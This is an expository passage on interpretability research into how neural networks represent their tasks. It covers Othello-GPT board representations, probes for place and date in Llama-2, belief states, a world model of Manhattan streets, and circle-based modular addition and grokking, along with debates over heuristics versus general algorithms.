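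MLP layers complicate the account as well. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that, in a model with 70 million parameters, deleting the top induction head reduced a measure of copying by 1.41, while deleting the MLP layer beside it reduced it by 2.16. Olsson and colleagues also found a head in an attention-only model that was not an induction head. For reasons they could not explain, deleting it had much the same effect as undoing the abrupt change in training.

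Nobody has measured what share of a large model's behaviour induction heads account for. The rule could supply the right answer for the 31.7 per cent of tokens that Şahin and colleagues excluded, so that figure is a rough ceiling for literal copying in their training text. The heads' share is probably smaller, because a model could predict many of those tokens from its knowledge of the language. Copying meanings could extend the rule's reach, but by an unknown amount.

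Induction heads also explain little of what a model gains from size. After the abrupt change, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about 0.4 in small and large models alike. Larger models still predicted better throughout a text, but Olsson and colleagues found that most of their advantage arose within the first ten tokens, when there is hardly anything to copy. They suggest that larger models may know more about the world. If so, most of what scale adds is the kind of knowledge that, on the long-inventory view, would need a long description.

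## Linear representations of boards, places and hidden states

A network that predicts a sequence might keep a simple internal record of the situation that produces it, or it might rely only on a complicated mix of surface cues. The board game Othello is convenient for testing this because a short program can work out the board from the moves, so researchers know exactly what record to look for.

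Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A reader can therefore see from a list of moves which squares are occupied, but has to follow the whole game to work out the colours.

### A network that saw only lists of moves

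In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tokens, one for each square played. The data didn't indicate which squares were neighbours, what colour the discs were or that there was a board. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorising whole games can't explain this, because a version trained without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time on games that did.

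The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified 20.4 per cent of squares at best, compared with 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which were small networks with a hidden layer, reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. They still misclassified about 25 per cent of squares on the untrained network, so most of the computation of the board state must have happened in Othello-GPT rather than in the probes.

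To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed one disc with its colour changed. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. For altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network was therefore using its representation of the board to choose moves, even in positions unlike any in its training data.

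### From black and white to mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was inherently non-linear. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a linear one in the same network (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table shows the error rate of each kind of probe at its best layer.

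| Study | Probe | Labels | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Linear | Black, white, empty | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| 2022 | Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| 2023 | Linear | Black, white, empty | not given | 25.0% |
| 2023 | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 63.0% | 0.4% |

A little algebra explains why the labels matter so much. Suppose the activations contain a number *m*, which is 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and a number *t*, which is 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. A linear probe has to make do with a weighted sum,

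*a* × *m* + *b* × *t* + *k*,

which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Black discs occur when *m* and *t* are both 1 or both −1. Adding the probe's outputs for those two cases gives 2*k*, so *k* must be positive. White discs occur when *m* and *t* have opposite signs. Adding the outputs for those two cases also gives 2*k*, so *k* must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions.

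A linear probe can still identify empty squares, which make up about 53 per cent of the total. If it classified all of those correctly and assigned disc colours at random, it would be right about 53 + 47 ÷ 2 ≈ 76 per cent of the time. The linear probes for black and white scored 75 to 80 per cent, so they recovered very little information about colour.

The new labels also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single vector at each layer, rather than adjusting the activations in many small steps. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as far as with the earlier method.

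The weights were the same in both studies, so the apparent complexity came from the researchers' choice of variables. "Mine" and "yours" suit the network's task better because they make the rule for legal moves the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, and give an example from physics. If a network stored the square of the distance between two objects, a researcher looking for the distance would call the representation non-linear, although the square is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

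A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network has no simple description. Relabelling also needs limits, because a contrived enough label could make almost any activations look linear. "Mine" is a convincing label because people can explain it in a few words and because changing its representation in the network changes the moves as expected.

### Many local rules behind a clean board

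Late in a game, Othello-GPT probably uses both its representation of the board and simpler cues to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often computed all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the whole board. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. However, changing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11.

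A 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined how the network works out the state of the board. The researchers' best guess was that it combines many independent rules, each concerned with a small part of the board. If a player has placed a disc on A4 and the next two squares, B4 and C4, are occupied, one rule shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. The shift is sometimes wrong, for example when B4 already belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct it. The researchers also saw the recorded state of a square change back and forth from layer to layer, as they would expect if the network were adding up many fallible rules.

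The network seems to get from the board to the legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, each defined by a square, a direction and a length of line. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect, almost perfectly, a group of patterns that make the same move legal. The neurons in three of the eight layers covered 75 per cent of all the patterns this accurately. Deleting one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 per cent on average and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, such neurons lowered the probability of their move instead.

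A simple representation can therefore depend on complicated computation. "The network tracks whose disc is on each square" is short, clear and supported by interventions, but a full account of how it does so might need hundreds of rules. Some of those rules can be summarised briefly, since all 1,036 patterns follow from the one-sentence definition of a legal move. The rules for working out the colours may be harder to summarise, and the post explains only one of them in detail.

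The architecture may also explain some of the mess. A person would update the board after every move, but a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. As a reader of the post pointed out, a transformer can't compute each board from the finished previous one, because the next board has to be finished by the layer where the previous one becomes available. The network therefore has to build each board from partial results. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm. They note that its 25 million parameters left plenty of room for special rules, and that a smaller network might have to learn a more compact method.

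### Places and dates in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the names of almost 40,000 places to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They also trained probes to predict the dates of historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. The scores below are *r*² values for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. A perfect score is 1.

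| What the probe predicted | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 0.75 | 0.74 |

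Non-linear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones. The shared-structure view predicts this, since nobody designed the models to contain a map or a timeline.

But the probe, rather than the model, might supply the map. Suppose a model only had separate features for being in France, being in Japan and so on. A probe could give the first a weight of 47 and the second 36, the countries' approximate latitudes, and would then put every place near the middle of its country. The probe would score well even though the model had no information about where the countries are.

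Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would score 0.5. In the largest model, leaving a country out raised its error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right position. For historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference. The results favour a real map and timeline, but the researchers call the geographical evidence weak because a hierarchy of regions larger and smaller than countries could produce a similar result.

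The evidence that the models use this information is also limited. In the smallest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activation of a single neuron that tracks time and saw the predicted decade change in three examples, a famous song, a film and a book. A straight timeline may also be an incomplete picture of how the model stores dates. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data and model but looked for flexible functions of the release date instead of the date alone. It found several that a linear probe can read, and together they trace a curve through the activations.

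### Probabilities over hidden states

In Othello, the moves determine the board. More often, what a network has seen so far fits several possible situations, and the most useful record is a list of their probabilities. Mathematicians call this list a belief state, a term that implies nothing about minds.

For example, suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this for ever. Someone who starts reading at an arbitrary point and sees a 1 can work out where the machine is in its cycle:

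| Digit the machine was due to print | Probability beforehand | Chance that it would print 1 | Product | Probability after seeing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Random | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 1/2. If the next digit is also 1, it must be the random digit, and the digit after that will be 0.

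In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of machines like this one and looked for the probabilities in their activations. One machine had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. In theory, an optimal predictor's belief states for this machine form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle, and the mapped points formed this fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs and fitted the map again, all the points collapsed to the centre.

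Shai and colleagues also tested whether the network represented belief states or only the probability of the next symbol, which is what training rewards. Different belief states can give the same prediction. In the digit machine, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for someone who has seen nothing and for someone who has just seen 01, but only the second person knows that the random digit comes next. For the test, they used another machine, which prints two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an *r*² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The researchers had to combine the activations from all the layers to recover these belief states, so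 a probe of the final layer would have missed them.

Even a correct record could be too large for anyone to understand if a network had to track every combination of circumstances together. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested this with five independent processes. Each combination of their outputs had its own token, and nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five processes. Tracking one process takes two numbers, because its three-part description has to add up to 1. Tracking all the combinations together takes

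3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions,

but tracking each process separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activations lay in 11 dimensions. Larger networks with room for all 242 gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which made tracking the parts separately less accurate. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions early in training and used more only later, most noticeably when there was a lot of noise. This is evidence against the premise that training selects solutions without regard to legibility, because separate parts are much easier to describe than their combinations. But the networks were small, and the researchers had built the parts into the data, while the real world may not divide so neatly.

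### What a probe has to beat

A linear probe gets 80 per cent of Othello squares right on a trained network, but the same kind of probe gets 73 per cent right on an untrained one, so the first score is less impressive than it sounds. Each of the following comparisons tests a different way a high score could mislead.

| Compare the probe with | What might otherwise explain its score | Example |
|---|---|---|
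| A constant guess | The property is easy to guess | Always answering "empty" is right for 53% of Othello squares |
| The same probe on an untrained network | The input already contains the answer, or the probe works it out | Non-linear Othello probes are wrong about 25% of squares before training and 1.7% after |
| The same probe with shuffled labels | A probe with many weights can fit almost anything | The fractal collapses to a point |
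| Its score on categories left out of its training | The probe has learned the structure from its labels | Error for a country rises from 0.07 to 0.16 |
| A simpler property that usually accompanies the first | The network represents only the simpler one | Belief states fit with an *r*² of 0.95, next-symbol predictions with 0.31 |

These comparisons also need a strong enough baseline to be fair. In the 2023 Othello study, the probe on an untrained network misclassified about 63 per cent of squares, which is worse than always answering "empty". The error of about 27 per cent in the 2022 study is a stronger baseline, but the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" easily beats it too.

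Even a probe that passes all five does not show that the network uses the information. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that any network that predicts a process efficiently will contain some quantities that correlate with the process, so a correlation is expected. Interventions have shown that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, but they have not yet settled whether Llama-2 uses its world map.

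### A street map that looked incoherent

A network can use a record correctly on one step and still behave inconsistently over many steps. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that checking whether the next move is legal is a weak test of a world model. In a game where players drop discs into any of seven columns that still has room, and each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the game and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

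They therefore propose two tests that use longer sequences. The first checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same place. The second uses routes that end at different places and checks whether the network distinguishes the continuations that are possible after only one of them.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some networks learned from the shortest routes between two points, some from slightly varied routes and some from random walks. The next turn they predicted was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and a probe could apparently read the taxi's location from their activations. But the networks did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the routes the networks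 produced, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Forcing the taxi to take detours also made the networks much less reliable. The researchers found similar incoherence in networks trained on Othello and on logic puzzles.

Later work suggests that some of these failures come from poor planning rather than a poor map. A network that can't plan a long journey may produce impossible turns even if its map is good, so *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi experiment with test journeys that required planning no further ahead than those in training.

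In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) used activations from the network trained on random walks to identify intersections. At the best layer, they could identify 99.6 per cent of them with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also changed the activations to represent the taxi as being at an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network's next move reached the destination in at least one trial. To test the streets, they inserted the representation of an intersection, supplied a move and checked which intersections' representations grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 77 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93 per cent.

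They trace the illegal turns to overlap between the representations of different intersections. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so when the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for a wrong one can exceed it. This happens especially when a taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data and 5.4 per cent of a test based on the one used to reconstruct the map. On that test, 8.5 per cent of rides included an illegal turn. Removing the interfering signals reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure.

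The two-route test showed the clearest contrast between what the network did and what its activations encoded. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection. They could read that intersection correctly from the activations for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they moved the destination farther away, the average score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the taxi's location remained almost perfectly readable.

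This is good evidence that an incoherent map reconstructed from outputs doesn't imply an incoherent map inside the network. It doesn't refute the original finding, because Vafa and colleagues defined recovering the map in terms of the sequences a network accepts, and the network fails by that definition. The evidence is also limited, since the explanation of the illegal turns comes from the random-walk network and the results are weaker for streets than for intersections. "The network has a map of Manhattan" is a short and mostly faithful description of what the network stores internally, but predicting an unusual journey also requires knowing about the interference.

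### Orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) tests whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law behind them. Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the force. The researchers gave the trained network a little data on a new task, predicting forces, and examined how it extrapolated. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, its predictions should have followed Newton's law.

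The network predicted trajectories very accurately, but the formula that best described its predicted forces made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the forces did not emerge even in a model about the size of GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion tokens, and that the reason remained unclear.

Johannes Kepler described the shapes and timing of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them with a force, so a network could predict orbits without representing forces. It might instead use compact geometry or a collection of special cases. The researchers may have been looking for the wrong variables, as with black and white discs in Othello, but nobody has shown that other variables give a simple description of this network. The absence of Newton's law may still be a practical disadvantage. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that models that did better on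 this kind of test also did better when researchers trained them further on new tasks that depend on the same underlying world model.

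## Arithmetic as a test: one short method or many special cases

Arithmetic networks are easier to judge than a network that predicts orbits without Newton's law, for which nobody knows what short description, if any, would fit. Schoolchildren learn a short, exact method for adding, so researchers can check whether training produces that method, another one just as short, or a collection of heuristics. The results differ between small networks trained only on arithmetic and language models that learned it from text.

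### Adding on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because we subtract 12 from any total above 12. With a modulus of 113, we subtract 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 70 + 60 = 130 becomes 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums with this modulus. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 70 comes after 69.

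Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat addition as rotation, although it could have stored its training sums as a table. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, each is about 3.19 degrees after the one before. Then 70 is at 223.0 degrees and 60 is at 191.2. These angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. Completing the full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113.

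The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the circle. It starts by converting 70 into a cosine of −0.73 and a sine of −0.68, and 60 into −0.98 and −0.19. Its attention and MLP layers then combine these using two identities from school trigonometry, where *A* and *B* are the angles of the two numbers:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* × cos *B* − sin *A* × sin *B* = 0.72 − 0.13 = 0.59

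sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* × cos *B* + cos *A* × sin *B* = 0.67 + 0.14 = 0.81

These are the coordinates of 17. Finally, the output weights give every possible answer a score. For an answer at angle *C*, the score is

cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) = cos(*A* + *B*) × cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) × sin *C*,

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *C* is the position of the correct answer.

With a single circle, 17 would score only slightly higher than its neighbour 18, which would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles on which successive numbers lie much farther apart. The study's main network used five, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the 3.19 degrees above. The table shows some scores for 70 + 60 if all five circles count equally.

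| Possible answer | Step × 14 | Step × 35 | Step × 41 | Step × 42 | Step × 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The answer 25 does well on three of the circles, but only 17 gets full marks on all five.

Interventions support this account. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a formula based on a single circle. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Deleting any one of the five circles from the output made the predictions much worse, while deleting everything except the five circles lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 sums, about 1.4 million in total, and a formula with five adjustable numbers accounts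 for 95 per cent of their variation.

This description is short, faithful and legible, although a child would not use the method it describes. It leaves out the parts of the network that don't fit the formula. Those parts slightly harmed the network's predictions, but an account of every weight would have to include them.

### Why the general method wins

The network learned this method through grokking, a late switch from memorising to generalising, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. It soon got all its training sums right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the training data before it did well on new sums.

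Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by measuring the loss with only the five circles and with everything except them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network mostly memorised. It then built up the circles until about pass 9,400, but it still answered new sums poorly because parts of the memorised solution remained. Its answers to new sums improved suddenly only when it shed those parts, between passes 9,400 and 14,000. A general method can therefore develop gradually inside a network while its test scores hardly change.

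Memorising already gave the right answers on the training sums, so something else must have favoured the circles. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the switch to weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. With weight decay, training minimises

prediction loss + α × ½ × (sum of the squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that gets every training example right can still reduce its prediction loss by giving the right answers higher scores. But higher scores take larger weights, which the penalty discourages. A circuit that produces the same scores with smaller weights is more efficient, so training strengthens it and weakens its rivals.

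Suppose, using invented numbers, that a general circuit incurs a penalty of 1,000 units however many examples there are, while memorising incurs one unit per example. Memorising has the lower penalty until there are 1,000 examples, after which the general circuit does. Grokking happens when the general circuit has the lower penalty but takes longer to learn, so the network memorises first and switches later.

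Varma and colleagues derived several predictions from this and tested them. They trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and found that these needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, while networks that used the general circuit did not. They also took networks that had already learned to add and kept training them on a small subset of the same sums. Below a certain subset size, the networks went back to memorising and got almost every other sum wrong. As predicted, this threshold did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Close to the threshold, a few networks learned a mixture of the two solutions, and one of these networks got 83 per cent of new sums right.

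The networks that went back to memorising had learned a short method, but lost it once a list of cases needed smaller weights. This suggests that training does not favour short methods as such. Weight decay favours small weights, and a rule that covers every case needs smaller weights than a long enough list of cases. With enough examples, training can therefore favour a legible solution even though no part of it rewards legibility.

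### When the pressure is absent

With too few examples, memorising remains more efficient than learning a general method. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the sums did not generalise even after 40,000 passes through the training data. When the modulus is small, even the complete set of sums may be too small.

Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks did not generalise on this task. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it is slower, and Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is therefore incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights in training, has its own bias towards general circuits. The bias towards simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured could be part of this.

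The kind of constraint also affects how briefly we can describe a network. Nanda and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training so that a network can't rely on any one of them. With light dropout, the networks answered about 99.6 per cent of new sums correctly, but they used eight or nine circles, and the cosine formula accounted for only 71 to 74 per cent of the variation in their scores. The researchers think these networks may have needed more training, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of what it computes. Whatever the reason, two networks can do nearly the same task about equally well even though one takes much longer to describe.

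Realistic tasks complicate the argument. Modular addition has one cluster of inefficient memorising circuits and one of efficient general circuits, with nothing in between. Varma and colleagues expect a model of ordinary language to need many kinds of circuit, with a wide range of efficiencies. Some of these could be heuristics that handle most cases with small weights, and a general method might not be efficient enough to displace them. Language models also rarely see the same sum many times. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on an endless supply of new five-digit sums, it learned to add without first memorising, while a network restricted to 700 examples went through grokking. So the late switch to a general method is partly a product of small training sets, and a model that never shows it may still have found a general method.

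### One method in several versions

Networks that learn modular addition don't all use the circles in the same way. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some transformers average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and that some do both. The average of the points for 70 and 60 lies in the direction of 207.1 degrees, and doubling that gives 414.2, so the average contains the same information about the sum. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) claim that all these versions share one abstract algorithm, which approximates the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Similarly, each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie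 close together on its circle, and combining many such groups singles out the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues report that the algorithm fits transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In most of these networks, the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so making the modulus ten times larger multiplies the number of possible sums by 100 but adds only a roughly fixed number of circles. This is good evidence for the shared-structure view on one task, though the shared description leaves out which circles a particular network uses and how it combines its inputs.

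Networks trained on modular multiplication at first seemed to use every possible circle at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing them with the circles that suit addition. Multiplication becomes addition if we write each number as a power of some base. With a modulus of 7 and a base of 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, because 9 and 81 leave remainders of 2 and 4. To multiply 2 by 4, we add the exponents to get 3⁶ = 729, which leaves a remainder of 1, as 2 × 4 = 8 does. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of size, a few circles could again describe the network. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, the network had looked complicated because researchers were using the wrong variables.

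### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, but Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three of them represent numbers on a helix, which is close to the circle method. A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, combines a circle with a straight line, so a position on it can encode a number's size as well as its remainder. In one model, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum. Later MLP layers and a few attention heads use it to produce the answer. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters described the activations better than a general-purpose statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

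*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics". The researchers labelled individual neurons with the rules they seem to follow. They gave one neuron two labels, the first for results between 4 and 6 and the second for results with a certain pattern of digits. It promotes 5 most strongly, which fits the labels, but its top ten numbers also include 948 and 891, which don't obviously fit the first label.

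Several imprecise rules can still give an exact answer. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is correct. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites the rough estimate as a sign that the model relies on heuristics instead of a single algorithm for addition.

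These accounts may partly describe the same thing at different levels. On a circle with ten positions, 36 and 59 would sit at 6 and 9, and adding their angles would give 5, so the last-digit path could be one turn of a helix. The rough estimate could come from the helix's straight component. A neuron that responds to a short stretch of such a circle would look like a heuristic for answers ending in certain digits, such as 4, 5 or 6. Someone who labelled the neurons of the small modular network one at a time might also call it a bag of heuristics, since each neuron favours a group of answers and only their combination gives the right one.

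The accounts do conflict over whether the rules form a system. If a helix underlies them, a researcher who knew its shape could predict what an unexamined neuron does, and the rules would cover all numbers evenly. If the rules are independent, each has its own range and gaps, and a full description has to list every rule. Interventions could help decide between the two accounts. Moving a number's representation along the helix should shift the answer by a matching amount in every sum, while deleting the neurons for one independent rule should harm only the sums that rule covers.

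A model could also use both, with a helix for most of the calculation and separate rules to sharpen or correct the result. The long-inventory view predicts this, and it seems the most likely reading of the evidence. It would also fit the one-digit shortcut for carries that *The Lookahead Limitation* reports, since a short geometric method for small numbers may not work for long sums, which a model must write out in several steps. However, these studies examined different models and all date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may add differently.

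### The right output from disordered internals

Kumar and colleagues propose that heuristics like these are symptoms of a more general problem. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis says that networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to have disordered internals even when their output is right. "Fractured" means that a network uses several separate mechanisms where one would do, such as counting bricks with one mechanism and apples with another. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other, as when the kind of object interferes with the count. Kumar and colleagues compare such networks to badly written software, full of copied code and special cases.

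The main experiment compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs the pixel's colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and researchers can draw each neuron's activation as a picture too.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and visitors chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation, without any set goal. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues copied the first one's structure, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. The two networks produced effectively identical pictures.

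The internals were very different. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the picture became symmetric only in the final layer, and changing any weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which builds on the hypothesis, describes such networks as equivalent in their outputs but not in how they respond to intervention.

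The experiment also fits the inference from Sutton's essay fairly well. People guided the breeding at every step, and the orderly internal structure disappeared when an automatic method optimized for a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues don't attribute this only to gradient descent. When other researchers used the evolutionary program behind Picbreeder to evolve a particular picture without human guidance, the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals.

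They think the order of learning may explain the difference. The bred network's ancestors produced symmetric images long before they produced a face, and a face before a skull, so each step could build on the last. A language model learns from texts about arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it might develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus problems before it has a general method for adding.

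The trained network might still be orderly in variables that Kumar and colleagues did not try. Multiplication and Othello show that this can happen. They looked for more natural directions in the activations and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. These results make hidden order less likely, but such a search could easily miss variables as specific as the exponents in modular multiplication.

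Modular addition is a stronger reply, because gradient descent with a fixed objective did find a single shared mechanism there. The difference may lie in the training. Thousands of sums follow one rule, and weight decay penalized treating them separately. A network trained on a single skull image benefits far less from representing symmetry, and the training procedure that Kumar and colleagues describe includes no penalty on large weights, so the pressure that Varma and colleagues identified may have been missing.

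Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. More training may have merged separate mechanisms into one, or GPT-4 may have had enough separate mechanisms to cover every case. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and we can't tell from the answers alone which is right. They expect fractures to persist longest where training data are scarce, such as at the frontiers of research.

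Kumar and colleagues argue that disordered internals matter even when the output is right, because a network needs orderly ones to generalise, create and keep learning. They also distinguish orderly internals from short ones, since the shortest possible network for drawing the skull might have no separate control for the mouth.

To help settle the role of data, they suggest training a network to draw two different skulls, then four, then eight, and eventually a vast number. If symmetry began to appear in the early layers as the number grew, the disorder in the original experiment would seem to come from training on a single picture. If the drawings improved but the network only added more patchwork, that would be much better evidence that scale alone doesn't produce shared structure.

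## Whether the mess is in the network or in the units of description

A network can look disordered because researchers describe it in the wrong variables. This happened with a network trained on the board game Othello, until researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A language model has at least hundreds of thousands of neurons, and nobody knows in advance what its natural units are. Researchers have tried single neurons, directions across many neurons and curved shapes, and in 2026 some of them went back to neurons.

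### Why neurons looked like the wrong unit

Early attempts to label neurons gave confusing results. In the image classifier ResNet50, one neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such polysemantic neurons to a basic fact of linear algebra, that choosing new axes changes a point's coordinates without moving the point. If a network's features lie along one set of axes and its neurons along another, each neuron will respond to several features, even when there are enough neurons for all of them.

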